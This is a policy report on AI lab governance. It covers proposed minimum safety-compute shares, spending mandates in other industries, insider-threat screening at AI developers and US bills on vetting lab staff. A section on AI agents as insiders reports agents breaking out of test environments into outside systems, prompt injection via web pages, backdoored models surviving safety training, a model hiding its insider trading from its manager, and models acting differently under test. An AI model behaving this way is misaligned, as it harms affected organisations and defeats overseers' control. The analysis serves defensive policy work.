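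SB 53 addresses one weakness of OpenAI's promise by protecting employees who report catastrophic risks, though an employee who reported only that a safety team was short of chips might not qualify. The most detailed information about a developer's compute came from Anthropic's accounts, which it published because American securities law requires a company to do so before it sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in those accounts. A regulator who wanted to know the share of compute that goes to safety could ask for one more line in accounts of this kind.

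The penalties would have to be larger than those in SB 53, which caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent about $2 million an hour on compute in the first half of 2026, so the maximum fine equals about half an hour of that spending. If a safety share would cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, a fine of that size would do little to make it comply.

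## What happened when other industries were told how much to spend

Governments and courts have imposed spending requirements in several industries, and some of these have been in force long enough for economists and auditors to study them. India's rule on corporate giving and the American rule on health insurance set a percentage, as a minimum safety share would. The rules for Equifax, Boeing and California's electric utilities require fixed sums, and each followed a disaster.

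| Who must spend | Requirement | Measured against | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Indian companies | 2% on social projects | Average net profit over three years | A committee of the company's own board |
| US health insurers | 80 or 85% on care and quality | Premiums | Federal government, from yearly reports |
| Equifax | At least $1 billion on data security | Fixed sum over five years | Independent assessor and a court |
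| Boeing | At least $455 million on compliance, safety and quality | Fixed sum over the term of an agreement | At first a monitor, later a consultant |
| California's large electric utilities | $5 billion of wildfire investment without profit for shareholders, later $6 billion more | Fixed sums shared among the companies | Two state agencies |

### India's 2 percent rule

Section 135 of India's Companies Act of 2013 requires large or profitable companies to spend 2 percent of their average net profit on corporate social responsibility (CSR), such as education projects. It took effect in the 2014–15 financial year and covers, among others, any company with a yearly net profit of at least 50 million rupees, then a little over $800,000. Sen (2023) describes the law as an attempt to "softly coerce" companies. Dharmapala and Khanna note that it originally worked on a comply-or-explain basis, so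 a company that spent less had to say why. A committee of the company's board has wide discretion over the projects, according to *Beyond disclosure*, a study that put the law's expected reach at more than 3,000 companies and about $2 billion of spending.

The profit threshold helps separate the law's effect from other possible causes of higher CSR spending after 2014, such as growing profits. A company that earned 51 million rupees had to follow the rule, while an otherwise similar company that earned 49 million did not. If a gap opened between such companies after 2014, the law probably caused it. Dharmapala and Khanna (2016) used this method, called regression discontinuity, in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*. They also collected detailed CSR data by hand for a group of large firms. After the law took effect, large firms that had been spending less than 2 percent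 raised their CSR spending, and those that had been spending more cut it.

This is direct evidence of a required minimum becoming a maximum, but it is weaker than a comparison of firms on either side of the threshold, because no equally large firms were exempt from the law. Chance could also explain part of the pattern. Regardless of the law, a company that gave 4 percent in the year of a flood would probably have given less the next year, and one that gave nothing in a bad year would probably have given more.

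Later studies reached different conclusions. *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy* (Tantri, 2023) reports that the mandate led companies to reduce their CSR spending over a five-year period around the start of the law. *Choosing Beyond Compliance Over Dormancy* (Jain, Desai and colleagues, 2023) concludes that firms with high voluntary spending chose to go beyond what the law required. Most likely, a spending floor makes some generous companies cut back, but not all.

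One plausible reason for cutting back is that giving no longer sets a company apart once the law makes its rivals give too. AI companies have similar motives. Amodei says responsible practices help Anthropic recruit. A mandatory safety share would make safety spending less distinctive. Anthropic reported using about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in its sample week, so if a law required 5 percent, it would be above the minimum, as the Indian firms giving more than 2 percent were.

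It's harder to tell how much of the increase in reported CSR spending in India was new spending. A company that already paid for a clinic near its factory could start reporting it as CSR, and its accounts would show the same increase as if it had just opened the clinic. Light enforcement also makes it easier for some firms to disguise noncompliance. An AI law could limit relabelling by having developers report their safety compute for a year or two before the minimum takes effect, although a company that expected the law could understate how much it already used.

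### The minimum for health insurers

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires American health insurers to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical claims and improving the quality of care, or 85 percent in plans for large employers. The share spent this way is called the medical loss ratio. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers. The rule was meant to make insurance cheaper by limiting how much of each premium can go to profit and administration.

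Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $72 million in claims. Under the 80 percent rule, it must refund its customers $8 million. But it could bargain less hard with hospitals, let claims rise to $80 million and refund nothing. Its owners would be no worse off, and it would save some effort.

The insurer may even gain from higher costs, because the rule limits its margin as a share of premiums, not in dollars. With $80 million of claims, it can charge $100 million in premiums and keep $20 million for profit and administration. If claims rise to $88 million, it can charge $110 million and keep $22 million. The blog Healthcare Economist (2023) explains that without the rule, an insurer would keep everything it saved by cutting costs.

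*Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) tested whether insurers responded this way. It used a difference-in-differences method, comparing changes in claims at insurers that the rule affected more and less. This removes the effect of anything that changed for all insurers alike, such as hospital prices. Claims rose almost one-for-one with an insurer's distance below the minimum, by 7 percent for individual policies and 2 percent for group policies. The 2017 version of the paper found no effect on premiums.

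The increase was largest at the insurers furthest below the line, which strengthens the case that the rule caused it, since a general rise in medical costs would not have followed that pattern. It is less clear whether patients lost out. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Marone suggests that some of the extra claims probably reflected lower out-of-pocket costs for customers. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the three economists also do not say whether society was better or worse off.

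Many insurers reached the required ratio. A separate study, *Health Insurers' Claims and Premiums Under the Affordable Care Act*, found that 52 percent of noncompliant plans later complied, while 14 percent of compliant plans later fell below the minimum. Some of this movement is chance, since a few very sick patients can lift a small plan above the minimum for a year. Still, together the two studies suggest that a percentage rule can change what companies spend without producing the benefit lawmakers wanted.

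An AI company would have less incentive to inflate costs, because a safety spending floor does not limit its profits and it would gain nothing by spending far above the minimum. But a company spending only the minimum would have little reason to make safety research cheaper. If its safety team learned to run the same tests with half the chips, the company would have to find another safety use for the other half.

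### Equifax and Boeing

Equifax, a credit bureau, exposed the personal data of about 147 million people in a 2017 breach. Claims Journal's *Equifax Agrees to Pay $700 Million to Settle U.S. Breach Probe* (2019) reports that a class-action settlement required the company to spend at least $1 billion on data security. According to Security Magazine, Equifax had to spend the money on "data security and related technology" over five years, with an independent assessor auditing compliance and a court enforcing it.

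A related order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulates the quality of the work. Every two years, an FTC-approved outside assessor must take independent samples, interview employees and review documents. Equifax's board must also certify the company's compliance each year. Certifying compliance gives the board a reason to ask whether the work got done, which a spending total alone would not do.

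These are strong terms, but there seems to be no public study of whether the spending made Equifax safer. Such a study would be difficult. Suppose the company had a 5 percent chance of a major breach each year and the spending halved it. The chance of avoiding a major breach for five years would rise only from 77 to 88 percent, so five years without one would be weak evidence that the spending had worked. "Related technology" is also broad enough to include computer upgrades that Equifax would have bought anyway.

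After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, Boeing promised the Justice Department in 2021 that it would improve how it detects and prevents fraud. Three years later, prosecutors said it had failed to make the changes (OPB, 2025). The plea agreement of July 2024 therefore set a minimum of $455 million for Boeing to spend on compliance, quality and safety over three years. The Justice Department (2024) described this as an increase of about 75 percent in average yearly spending, which implies that Boeing had been spending roughly $87 million a year.

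An independent monitor would have written a confidential report each year and published a summary. Boeing could not have used attorney-client privilege to withhold information from the monitor, according to Manufacturing Dive. But in December 2024 a federal judge rejected the deal, objecting that diversity policies might make race a factor in choosing the monitor. The 2025 agreement that replaced it kept the $455 million, but the Justice Department accepted a compliance consultant retained by Boeing instead of an independent monitor.

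Radical Compliance's blog post *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing* asked whether Boeing could count earlier spending increases towards the required $455 million, and how long it had to spend the money. According to Boeing's filing, the investment runs through the end of the agreement's term, but the filing doesn't specify whether earlier increases count. If Boeing had already planned to spend half of the $455 million, the requirement would add only the other half. There is no good public evidence yet on whether the spending has made Boeing's aircraft safer.

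Boeing's renegotiated agreement kept the required sum but dropped the independent monitor. One case can't establish a pattern, and the obstacle here was a judge's objection rather than Boeing's resistance. Still, lawmakers negotiating over AI could easily end up with a spending requirement and no monitor, because a budget figure is simpler to agree on than the powers of an outsider with access to a company's secrets.

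### California's wildfire spending

Power lines have started some of California's worst wildfires. Each utility must submit a wildfire mitigation plan, which the state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety approves or rejects. A separate regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decides how much customers pay for the work.

A utility normally earns a profit on what it builds. If it invests $1 billion, half of it shareholders' money, and the regulator allows the shareholders a 10 percent return, customers pay them about $50 million in the first year on top of the other costs. According to a California Senate analysis, Assembly Bill No. 1054, passed in 2019, removed this profit from the first $5 billion that the large utilities together invest in wildfire prevention. *Public Utilities Code section 8386.10* does the same for another $6 billion of investments approved from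 January 2026.

The duty to do the work comes from the approved plans, so neither sum is a minimum in the usual sense. Excluding shareholder profit avoids part of the insurers' problem, since a utility cannot earn more by making these projects more expensive. But the exclusion covers only part of the spending. CLEE's *Lower Return on Equity for Wildfire Capital Expenditures* (2026) puts the prevention costs that California authorised between 2019 and 2024 at $26.6 billion, including operating costs such as tree trimming.

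Customers pay for most of a utility's work through general rates, which the CPUC sets in advance from a forecast of several years' costs. The utility does not have to spend the money exactly as forecast, and if it spends less in total, its shareholders earn more. It records the cost of unexpected wildfire work in separate accounts and can later ask to charge customers for it, if the general rates do not already cover it.

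State regulators hired the accounting firm Crowe to check whether the utilities were charging customers twice. Crowe's *Performance Audit of Southern California Edison Wildfire Mitigation Plan Expenditures* (2021) found that Edison had deferred authorised projects worth $700.4 million between 2018 and 2020 and used the money for wildfire work, which it also recorded in the separate accounts. If Edison never completed the deferred projects, customers could pay for them anyway and then pay again for the wildfire work.

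Edison rejected the finding and said some of the projects were late for other reasons. Crowe kept the whole amount in its total because Edison had not broken down the causes. The $700.4 million is therefore disputed, and it does not show that Edison withheld money from wildfire safety. According to Crowe, Edison moved the money to wildfire safety from other work. Some of that other work also mattered for safety. Edison later told the CPUC that from 2018 it had cut back on replacing underground cables to concentrate on wildfires. An AI company could likewise meet a minimum for alignment research by moving people from information security, if the law did not count security towards the minimum.

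At another utility, Crowe's *Performance Audit of Pacific Gas & Electric Wildfire Mitigation Plan Expenditures* (2021) questioned $59.8 million and warned that customers might be charged twice for nearly $1.5 billion more, which the company had not yet claimed. The questioned amount included $13.2 million of overheads, such as vehicles and buildings, and $10.7 million of ordinary wages. Crowe thought customers already paid for these through general rates. Pacific Gas & Electric replied that the wildfire work was new, so its share of the overheads was also new. The company cited an Ernst & Young audit that had found all of its 2019 wildfire costs to be additional.

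Two auditors with access to PG&E's records reached opposite conclusions because the answer depends on what the company would have spent without the wildfire program, which invoices can't show. The same dispute would arise if an AI company moved existing engineers to safety work.

A company can exceed its authorised safety spending overall and still underspend in one area. According to CPUC's *The 2024 Southern California Edison Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025), Edison spent 6 percent more than authorised on safety, reliability and maintenance between 2021 and 2024, but its capital spending on transmission, the high-voltage part of the network, was $1.24 billion, or 29 percent, below the authorised amount. The Los Angeles Times' *Edison Neglected Aging Lines* reports that the company had spent heavily on the smaller lines that serve neighbourhoods, which it considered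 more likely to start fires, while falling behind on planned transmission work.

In January 2025 Edison's transmission lines may have started two fires in Los Angeles County, including the Eaton fire, which killed 19 people. Survivors have blamed the unspent money, but the government had not released its findings on the fire by April 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *California Fire Survivors Call for Accounting Firm to Audit Edison's Wildfire Prevention*. Edison denies that its transmission maintenance had suffered. Even if one of its lines did start the fire, investigators would still have to show that the missing work would have prevented it. Edison's decision to spend the money on lines it thought riskier may also have been reasonable at the time.

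The same CPUC review describes a company that spent its budget without finishing the planned work. In 2024 Edison spent $100 million on replacing deteriorated transmission poles, almost exactly the authorised amount, but replaced 2,008 poles instead of 3,570. Each pole cost about $50,000 rather than the $28,000 that the budget implied. Inflation or more difficult sites may explain much of the difference, so it does not necessarily indicate waste, but an auditor who checked only the spending would have found nothing wrong. Edison did not report how much work it did in 40 other programs or explain why it left this out.

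### Which conditions AI safety meets

An insurer's claims are the clearest spending category in these cases, because every payment goes to someone outside the company who sends a bill. India's category was much looser, yet large firms that had spent less than 2 percent still raised their spending. So a clear category doesn't seem necessary to get companies to spend more, but regulators need one to find out where the money went. Crowe found that both utilities used different cost categories in their wildfire plans than in their general rate requests, which made the extra wildfire costs hard to track. Only part of AI safety spending falls into a clear category. Payments to outside testers resemble insurance claims, but most of the work happens inside the company, where safety and capability research overlap.

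Auditors' access is the condition a law could most easily create. Crowe's staff examined invoices and timesheets, interviewed managers and reconciled Edison's cost database with its published accounts. METR's access at Anthropic may be broad enough for similar work, but OpenAI's assessors have less. Who appoints the auditor also matters. A bill before the California Assembly would have the CPUC choose auditors with no financial ties to the utility, whereas AI companies still choose their own evaluators. According to Consumer Watchdog, the utilities oppose the bill, and a lobbyist for one of them called the audits duplicative.

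Giving auditors access does little good if nobody acts on what they find. The California State Auditor (2022) concluded that the state's wildfire oversight did not hold utilities accountable enough. According to Courthouse News, the state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety had approved plans even though some utilities had not shown that they were doing the most important work first. An AI regulator might do the same if its staff could check whether a safety budget was large enough but not whether the company was spending it on the right problems.

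AI safety is furthest from meeting the condition that results be measurable. California can count replaced poles and completed inspections. Energy Safety (2026) audited Edison's tree-clearing and related work for 2024 and found improvement in 12 of 13 programs and a problem with unfinished work orders in the other. Edison can act on these findings. The nearest equivalents for AI are measures such as the share of planted sabotage that a company's monitors catch. These cover only some of the work, and they measure the risk of catastrophe at least as indirectly as a pole count measures the risk of fire.

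The cases also differ in what happens to unspent money. An insurer that misses its ratio must refund the shortfall, so it saves nothing by underspending. A utility that spends less than forecast can keep the difference until the CPUC next sets its rates, and an Indian company that underspent originally only had to explain why. An AI law could copy the insurance rule by making a developer that missed its safety share give the shortfall, in money or compute, to independent researchers. The developer would then have no financial reason to underspend.

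## How personnel screening works and what it is meant to prevent

Personnel screening is meant to keep people who might misuse a developer's most sensitive systems from getting access, and to notice when someone who already has access becomes a risk. A check at hiring can serve only the first aim, because it can't detect a plan that someone forms later. Martin and Mercer (2025) report in *I'm Sorry Dave* that most known insiders turned against their employer after joining. Infiltrators, who join with hostile intentions, may be more common than the records suggest, since a trained one is harder to catch than an engineer who acts on impulse.

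### Five kinds of insider threat

Employees who steal for money or to help a rival usually want something they can sell or use in their next job, such as code, chip designs or model weights. A check at hiring could find an earlier theft, a lawsuit from a former employer or large debts, but it would miss a well-paid engineer with a clean record who steals three years later after getting a better offer.

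A foreign state could recruit an employee by paying them, appealing to their loyalties or threatening their family. Martin and Mercer think insiders recruited and directed by a hostile state can do the most harm. A hiring check could turn up relatives abroad, unexplained income or an undisclosed employer. But most people with relatives abroad will never hear from an intelligence service, and a service that plants its own agent will try to give that person a convincing history.

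Saboteurs don't need to take anything out of the company, so software that looks for large outgoing files would not detect them. Having a second engineer review every change is a better defence. A hiring check might reveal that an applicant damaged a previous employer's systems, but it can't predict a grievance that develops after hiring, such as one over a refused promotion.

Some employees might leak for ideological reasons, perhaps because they think powerful models should be available to everyone or that the company is hiding a danger. The publication of model weights cannot be undone, but giving a regulator evidence of a false safety claim may be lawful and useful. Interviewers could ask applicants about their views, but a company that treated worry about AI as a warning sign would turn away some of the people most likely to report misconduct.

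Careless employees can cause harm without meaning to. An engineer may copy weights to a storage system that anyone on the internet can read, or give a password to a caller who claims to be from technical support. A background check reveals almost nothing about this risk. Training helps, and so does software that blocks such mistakes.

### Cases at AI companies

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises the trial evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of trade secrets to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one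 Chinese company and began founding another. The Wire China (2026) describes him presenting to investors on a stage in Beijing in November 2023, while he still worked for Google.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, though MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

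Ding's sentence was one day short of twelve months in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient for a theft this serious. If penalties are usually this light, companies can't rely on the courts to deter thieves.

A background check when Google hired Ding in 2019 would probably have found nothing useful. He had lived in the United States since 2010 and had worked for several Silicon Valley companies, and the business ties that mattered at his trial began three years after he was hired. His Chinese citizenship would have been little help in identifying him as a risk, because many engineers who never steal anything are also Chinese citizens.

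Checks during Ding's employment could have found much more. Prosecutors said that he never told Google about either Chinese company, and that an intern used his badge several times to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Google could have discovered the badge use by comparing badge records with travel records or login locations. It could also have looked for large uploads to personal accounts, which Ding made for about a year.

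In the second case, an engineer was leaving for a competitor. In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI accuses Xuechen Li, one of the first engineers on its Grok model, of breach of contract, misappropriating trade secrets, unlawful computer access and fraud. The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025) reports xAI's account of events. Li allegedly copied confidential documents to a personal system on the day he gained access to about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says he deleted logs, renamed files to hide the copying, falsely certified that he had kept nothing, and later admitted the theft in writing.

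In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred Li from generative AI work at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that any secrets he held had been deleted, according to CCN's *Elon Musk*. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) also reported a criminal investigation. xAI sued OpenAI too, but the same judge dismissed that case for good in June 2026. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. Neither ruling decided whether Li stole anything.

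The alleged copying took place in July 2025, more than a year after Li joined xAI, so a hiring check could not have found it, but an alert on bulk copying to a personal device might have. The share sale would have been a poor warning sign by itself, because many employees of successful start-ups sell shares when they can.

Federal prosecutors have also charged a former OpenAI product engineer with hiding a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* says that he allegedly wanted to capture confidential conversations about the company's technology. Limits on who can open files offer little protection against a hidden microphone. If the allegation is true, whether a hiring check could have helped depends on when and why he decided to plant the recorder.

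Three cases can't show how common insider theft is, particularly as companies may not disclose the thefts they discover. None of the three is known to involve model weights.

### The steps of screening

Suppose an engineer called Ruth applies for a job at a frontier developer and isn't planning to steal anything. She owes a private lender $60,000 in gambling debts. Her brother lives in a country whose intelligence service might threaten him. A former employer once suspected her of copying files but never sued.

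The company first sorts jobs by how much harm each would let someone do. A web designer may need only an identity check, while anyone who can copy the model weights gets the full set of checks. If the company screens only new recruits, a product engineer who joins with little access and moves a year later to the team that stores the weights never goes through the stricter checks. Tying the checks to access fixes this, because the transfer then triggers them.

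**Identity proofing.** The company compares Ruth's face with her passport, confirms that the passport is genuine and asks her university to confirm her degree. These checks could expose an impostor, especially one applying for remote work. Ruth passes because she is who she claims to be.

**Criminal, financial and employment checks.** Ruth has no criminal record. Her credit report shows that she pays her cards on time but doesn't show the private loan. Her former employer confirms only her job title and dates, as many employers do to avoid being sued. The company therefore doesn't learn about the loan or the files, the two facts it would most like to know, unless a former colleague mentions the files.

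**Foreign ties.** A questionnaire asks about relatives, citizenships, travel and business interests abroad, and Ruth lists her brother, who lives abroad. The security team can then tell her whom to call if someone threatens him. Having a brother abroad is not a sign of disloyalty, and if the company rejected everyone with such a tie, applicants like Ruth would have a reason to leave it off the form.

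**Decision and appeal.** Someone outside the hiring team weighs the findings and can approve Ruth, refuse her or attach conditions, such as a duty to report any approach by a foreign official. If the company refuses her, she needs to know the reason and be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the decision. If the credit report had confused her with a bankrupt woman of the same name, for example, an appeal would let her correct the mistake. Employment, privacy and discrimination laws limit what the company may ask and how it may use the answers.

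**Continuous evaluation.** Two years later, the lender wins a court judgment against Ruth, and an automatic search of court records finds it. The security team can help her arrange repayment before anyone offers to clear the debt in return for the weights. The same search would miss an unpaid role at a foreign start-up if she kept it secret, as Ding did with his companies. How the company treats people who admit problems also matters, because Ruth will hide her debts if she expects to lose her job over them.

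**Departure.** When Ruth resigns, the company cancels her passwords, badge and access keys the same day, collects her laptop and has her certify that she has kept nothing. According to xAI, Li copied company material three days before resigning, so these steps would have come too late and the certificate would have been false. The company therefore also has to review what Ruth copied in the weeks before she resigned.

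### Access limits, two-person approval and monitoring

Reducing the number of people with access can lower the risk more than screening them. Suppose 50 engineers can each copy the weights alone, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying in a given year.

| Measure | Chance that at least one engineer tries in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
| Screening that halves each engineer's chance of trying | 2.5% |
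| Access for 10 engineers instead of 50 | 1.0% |
| Both | 0.5% |

These figures are invented, but it seems right to limit access before screening staff. A company that does so has to screen only 10 people thoroughly instead of 50. Many researchers can work through an interface that runs the model without giving them the file.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* that companies give people only the access they need for their work and require two or more administrators for critical security tasks. A thief would then need an accomplice, or a colleague who approves requests without reading them. The brief also calls for tools that log what staff do and detect unusual behaviour. xAI claims that Li deleted his logs, which, if true, shows why companies should keep copies that employees can't reach.

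These controls still leave a few people with unusual power, such as the administrators who grant access and the engineers who maintain the monitoring. These people could switch off the protections that constrain everyone else, so they are the most valuable to screen.

RAND, a research organisation, has proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers a company should be able to stop. Level 3 is the first to include insiders, and levels 4 and 5 cover increasingly serious operations by states. Screening therefore becomes relevant at level 3, and it matters more at levels 4 and 5 because a state can recruit or threaten staff.

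METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind policy with security levels in line with RAND's. The policy recommended level 2 for models that reached its first thresholds for help with cyberattacks or with biological and similar weapons. It recommended level 3 for models that substantially sped up AI development, and level 4 for models that could do the work of any of Google's teams of AI capability researchers. A model could therefore help people build weapons before its developer had to meet the first level that covers insiders. Google DeepMind also said the whole industry would have to adopt level 4, presumably because a company that did so alone would fall behind.

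### What companies say they do

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, and METR found that eleven of the policies covered the security of model weights. The table shows some of what the companies said about insiders and access.

| Company | Stated practice or goal |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protection against most attackers, including its own employees |
| Microsoft | For high-risk models, protection against most insider threats, with access to the weights of its most capable models limited to core research, safety and security teams |
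| Meta | For high-risk models, access for a core research team; for critical-risk models, a small number of experts |
| Cohere | Access based on an employee's role and granted only when needed, with tighter limits on unreleased weights |
| NVIDIA | Access initially limited to essential staff if a model shows frontier capabilities |
| xAI | Security sufficient to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical model information |

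Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The passages on weight security that METR quotes don't mention background checks on staff, and neither do the Frontier Model Forum's recommendations on insider threats. The companies may well run such checks, as many employers do, without describing them in a safety policy. But the public can't tell how strict the checks are, whether they cover contractors, or whether the companies ever repeat them.

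All of these are statements by the companies. METR compared their policies without inspecting their security, and the Frontier Model Forum drew on its members' published information and discussions with their security experts. According to xAI's own lawsuit, one engineer with a laptop took valuable secrets, which suggests that a general assurance of this kind is weak evidence of protection against employees. xAI may still have met its stated standard, since "critical model information" might mean only the weights.

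Outside assessments have so far added little information about staff vetting, because the evaluators embedded at OpenAI are there to study its models and safeguards. METR has a wider remit at Anthropic that could include staff security, but its access to internal systems doesn't by itself show that anyone has checked the vetting.

In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) expect security practices to remain uneven across the industry if companies regulate themselves. One of their more modest suggestions is to give developers wider access to the government's personnel-vetting programmes. This would address a weakness of private checks. A credit report can't reveal that an applicant has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer, but a government agency might know. However, the agency might be unable to explain its warning, which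 would make it much harder for the applicant to appeal.

### AI agents as insiders

In 2026, AI agents running in AI companies' test environments broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations. Vetting every employee would not have prevented these intrusions, although better-trained staff might have built more secure test environments.

Martin and Mercer argue that companies should apply ideas from personnel security to AI systems. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and note that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". A company that lets an AI agent edit its code or read its files trusts the agent much as it trusts an employee. Conventional cyber security protects the system from outside attack, but this isn't enough if the system itself causes the harm.

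Martin and Mercer compare human and AI insiders on five characteristics: whether the harmful act is deliberate, how far an outsider is directing it, how well the insider hides it, when the insider turns harmful, and how much access the insider has. An outsider might direct an AI agent by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads, which is a little like recruiting an employee. On timing, they cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to behave maliciously in secret, and safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Such a model would resemble an infiltrator who joins with hostile intentions.

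The comparison doesn't require AI systems to have human motives. In another of Martin and Mercer's examples, a model traded on inside information and hid the real reason from its manager. They say the model need not have intended to deceive in the way a person would. A company has good reason to limit such a model's access either way.

Several controls used for staff also work well for AI agents. A company can give an agent only the access its task requires, keep logs the agent can't alter, and cancel its credentials when the task ends. The company can also test a model thousands of times before trusting it, which no employer can do with a job applicant, though a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Financial and family checks have no obvious equivalent for agents.

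Two-person approval works poorly if both approvers are copies of the same AI model. Two engineers have separate histories and loyalties, so one may refuse what the other proposes, but two copies are likely to share the same flaw and may both approve the same harmful action. When one approver is a model, the other should be a human or a different model.

Personnel security is also a weaker model to copy than its long history suggests. In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) concede that there is limited evidence that many of its methods work, and call the field immature compared with cyber security.

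## Laws and bills on screening AI lab staff, and how compliance could be checked

American lawmakers have mostly proposed that AI companies report how they vet their staff, without requiring them to vet anyone. A company that checks only names and past employers can comply with a duty to report by saying so, but it might violate a duty to screen. The table shows which duty each law or bill contains.

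| Text | Who must act | What they must do | Duty to screen staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed its safety chapter | Run background checks on people who can reach unreleased weights | Yes, but the company decides what a check contains |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a framework that covers the protection of unreleased weights | Only if the company's own framework promises it |
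| S. 5601 (bill) | The Pentagon's largest AI contractors | Report their vetting, other security measures and serious incidents | No |
| House amendment of June 2026 | The Secretary of Defense | Issue guidance on vetting | No |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (bill) | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Write a security playbook with advice on vetting | No |

The European Code comes closest to a duty to screen. Its security measures include background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably get access to unreleased weights, and on those who can use the systems that control that access. The checks therefore cover administrators who grant permissions as well as researchers who use them. But the Code doesn't specify whether a check should look at debts and foreign ties or only at criminal records. A signatory may also replace a listed measure with another that protects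 the weights equally well.

In California, a developer risks a fine if its framework promises to screen everyone with access to the model weights and it fails to do so. If the framework mentions only encryption and access limits, the developer has no duty to screen staff.

### The bills in Congress

Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Kirsten Gillibrand (Democrat) introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on September 29, 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it would apply to companies that have or seek Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them. Of these companies, it would cover only those that spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or that use a model from a company that did.

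The Pentagon would have 180 days after enactment to write the detailed regulations. Contractors would then have to report their policies on vetting, insider threats, access controls and supply chains, and how they protect their models from theft and tampering. They would also have to report known or suspected incidents, such as espionage or sabotage, that materially affect the security of their models. They would submit this information with every bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. They would have to report anything that posed an acute national security risk to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and the Pentagon would have to tell the armed services committees of both chambers within seven days.

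These reports could influence behaviour even without a duty to screen. The Pentagon could prefer bidders with stricter vetting. A contractor that lied to win a contract could face a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. But a contractor that honestly reported weak vetting would have met its reporting obligation, and the Pentagon could still buy from it.

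The bill's coverage also depends on sales to the Pentagon, which have little to do with how much damage a stolen model could cause. A developer that sold only to businesses and consumers would not have to file reports. The Vanguard USA notes that the Pentagon left Anthropic out of agreements it announced with eight companies in May, during a dispute over the military use of Claude. The bill would cover a contractor that builds a $150 million planning tool on another company's model, but the engineers who could steal the weights work for the model's developer, and the contractor may know little about how the developer vets them.

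The notification system grew out of a bill that Gillibrand introduced in June. The bill also covers misconduct by models, including deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action that the Pentagon did not already know about (U.S. Senate, 2026). The 72-hour rule in S. 5601 seems broad enough to cover an AI agent acting as an insider, if the risk is acute.

The House amendment would cover more companies but require less of them. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would apply to any contractor that develops, maintains or operates AI systems for the Pentagon and has access to those systems or related technical information, regardless of the size of its contract or research budget. Within 180 days, the Secretary of Defense would have to issue guidance on vetting, access controls, auditing, monitoring and the detection of unusual behaviour.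 The guidance would identify the roles and systems that need more protection and scale the measures to the sensitivity of a person's access.

However, the amendment calls the guidance voluntary and states that nothing in it requires a contractor to adopt any measure, including any personnel policy. The Secretary would have a year to assess the risks, so the first guidance could come out six months before the assessment it should be based on. An updated version would follow, and Congress would get a report by July 2028. The guidance could still matter later if the Pentagon copied it into its contracts.

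Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, offered the amendment to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for decades and often uses to pass smaller bills. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), but offering an amendment doesn't put it into the bill. In the Senate, Banks and Adam Schiff filed an amendment on collaboration over AI security risks. The Congressional Record lists it as lying on the table, meaning that senators could still take it up. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its own version mentions security standards for AI agents but no insider-threat duty for the companies that make them.

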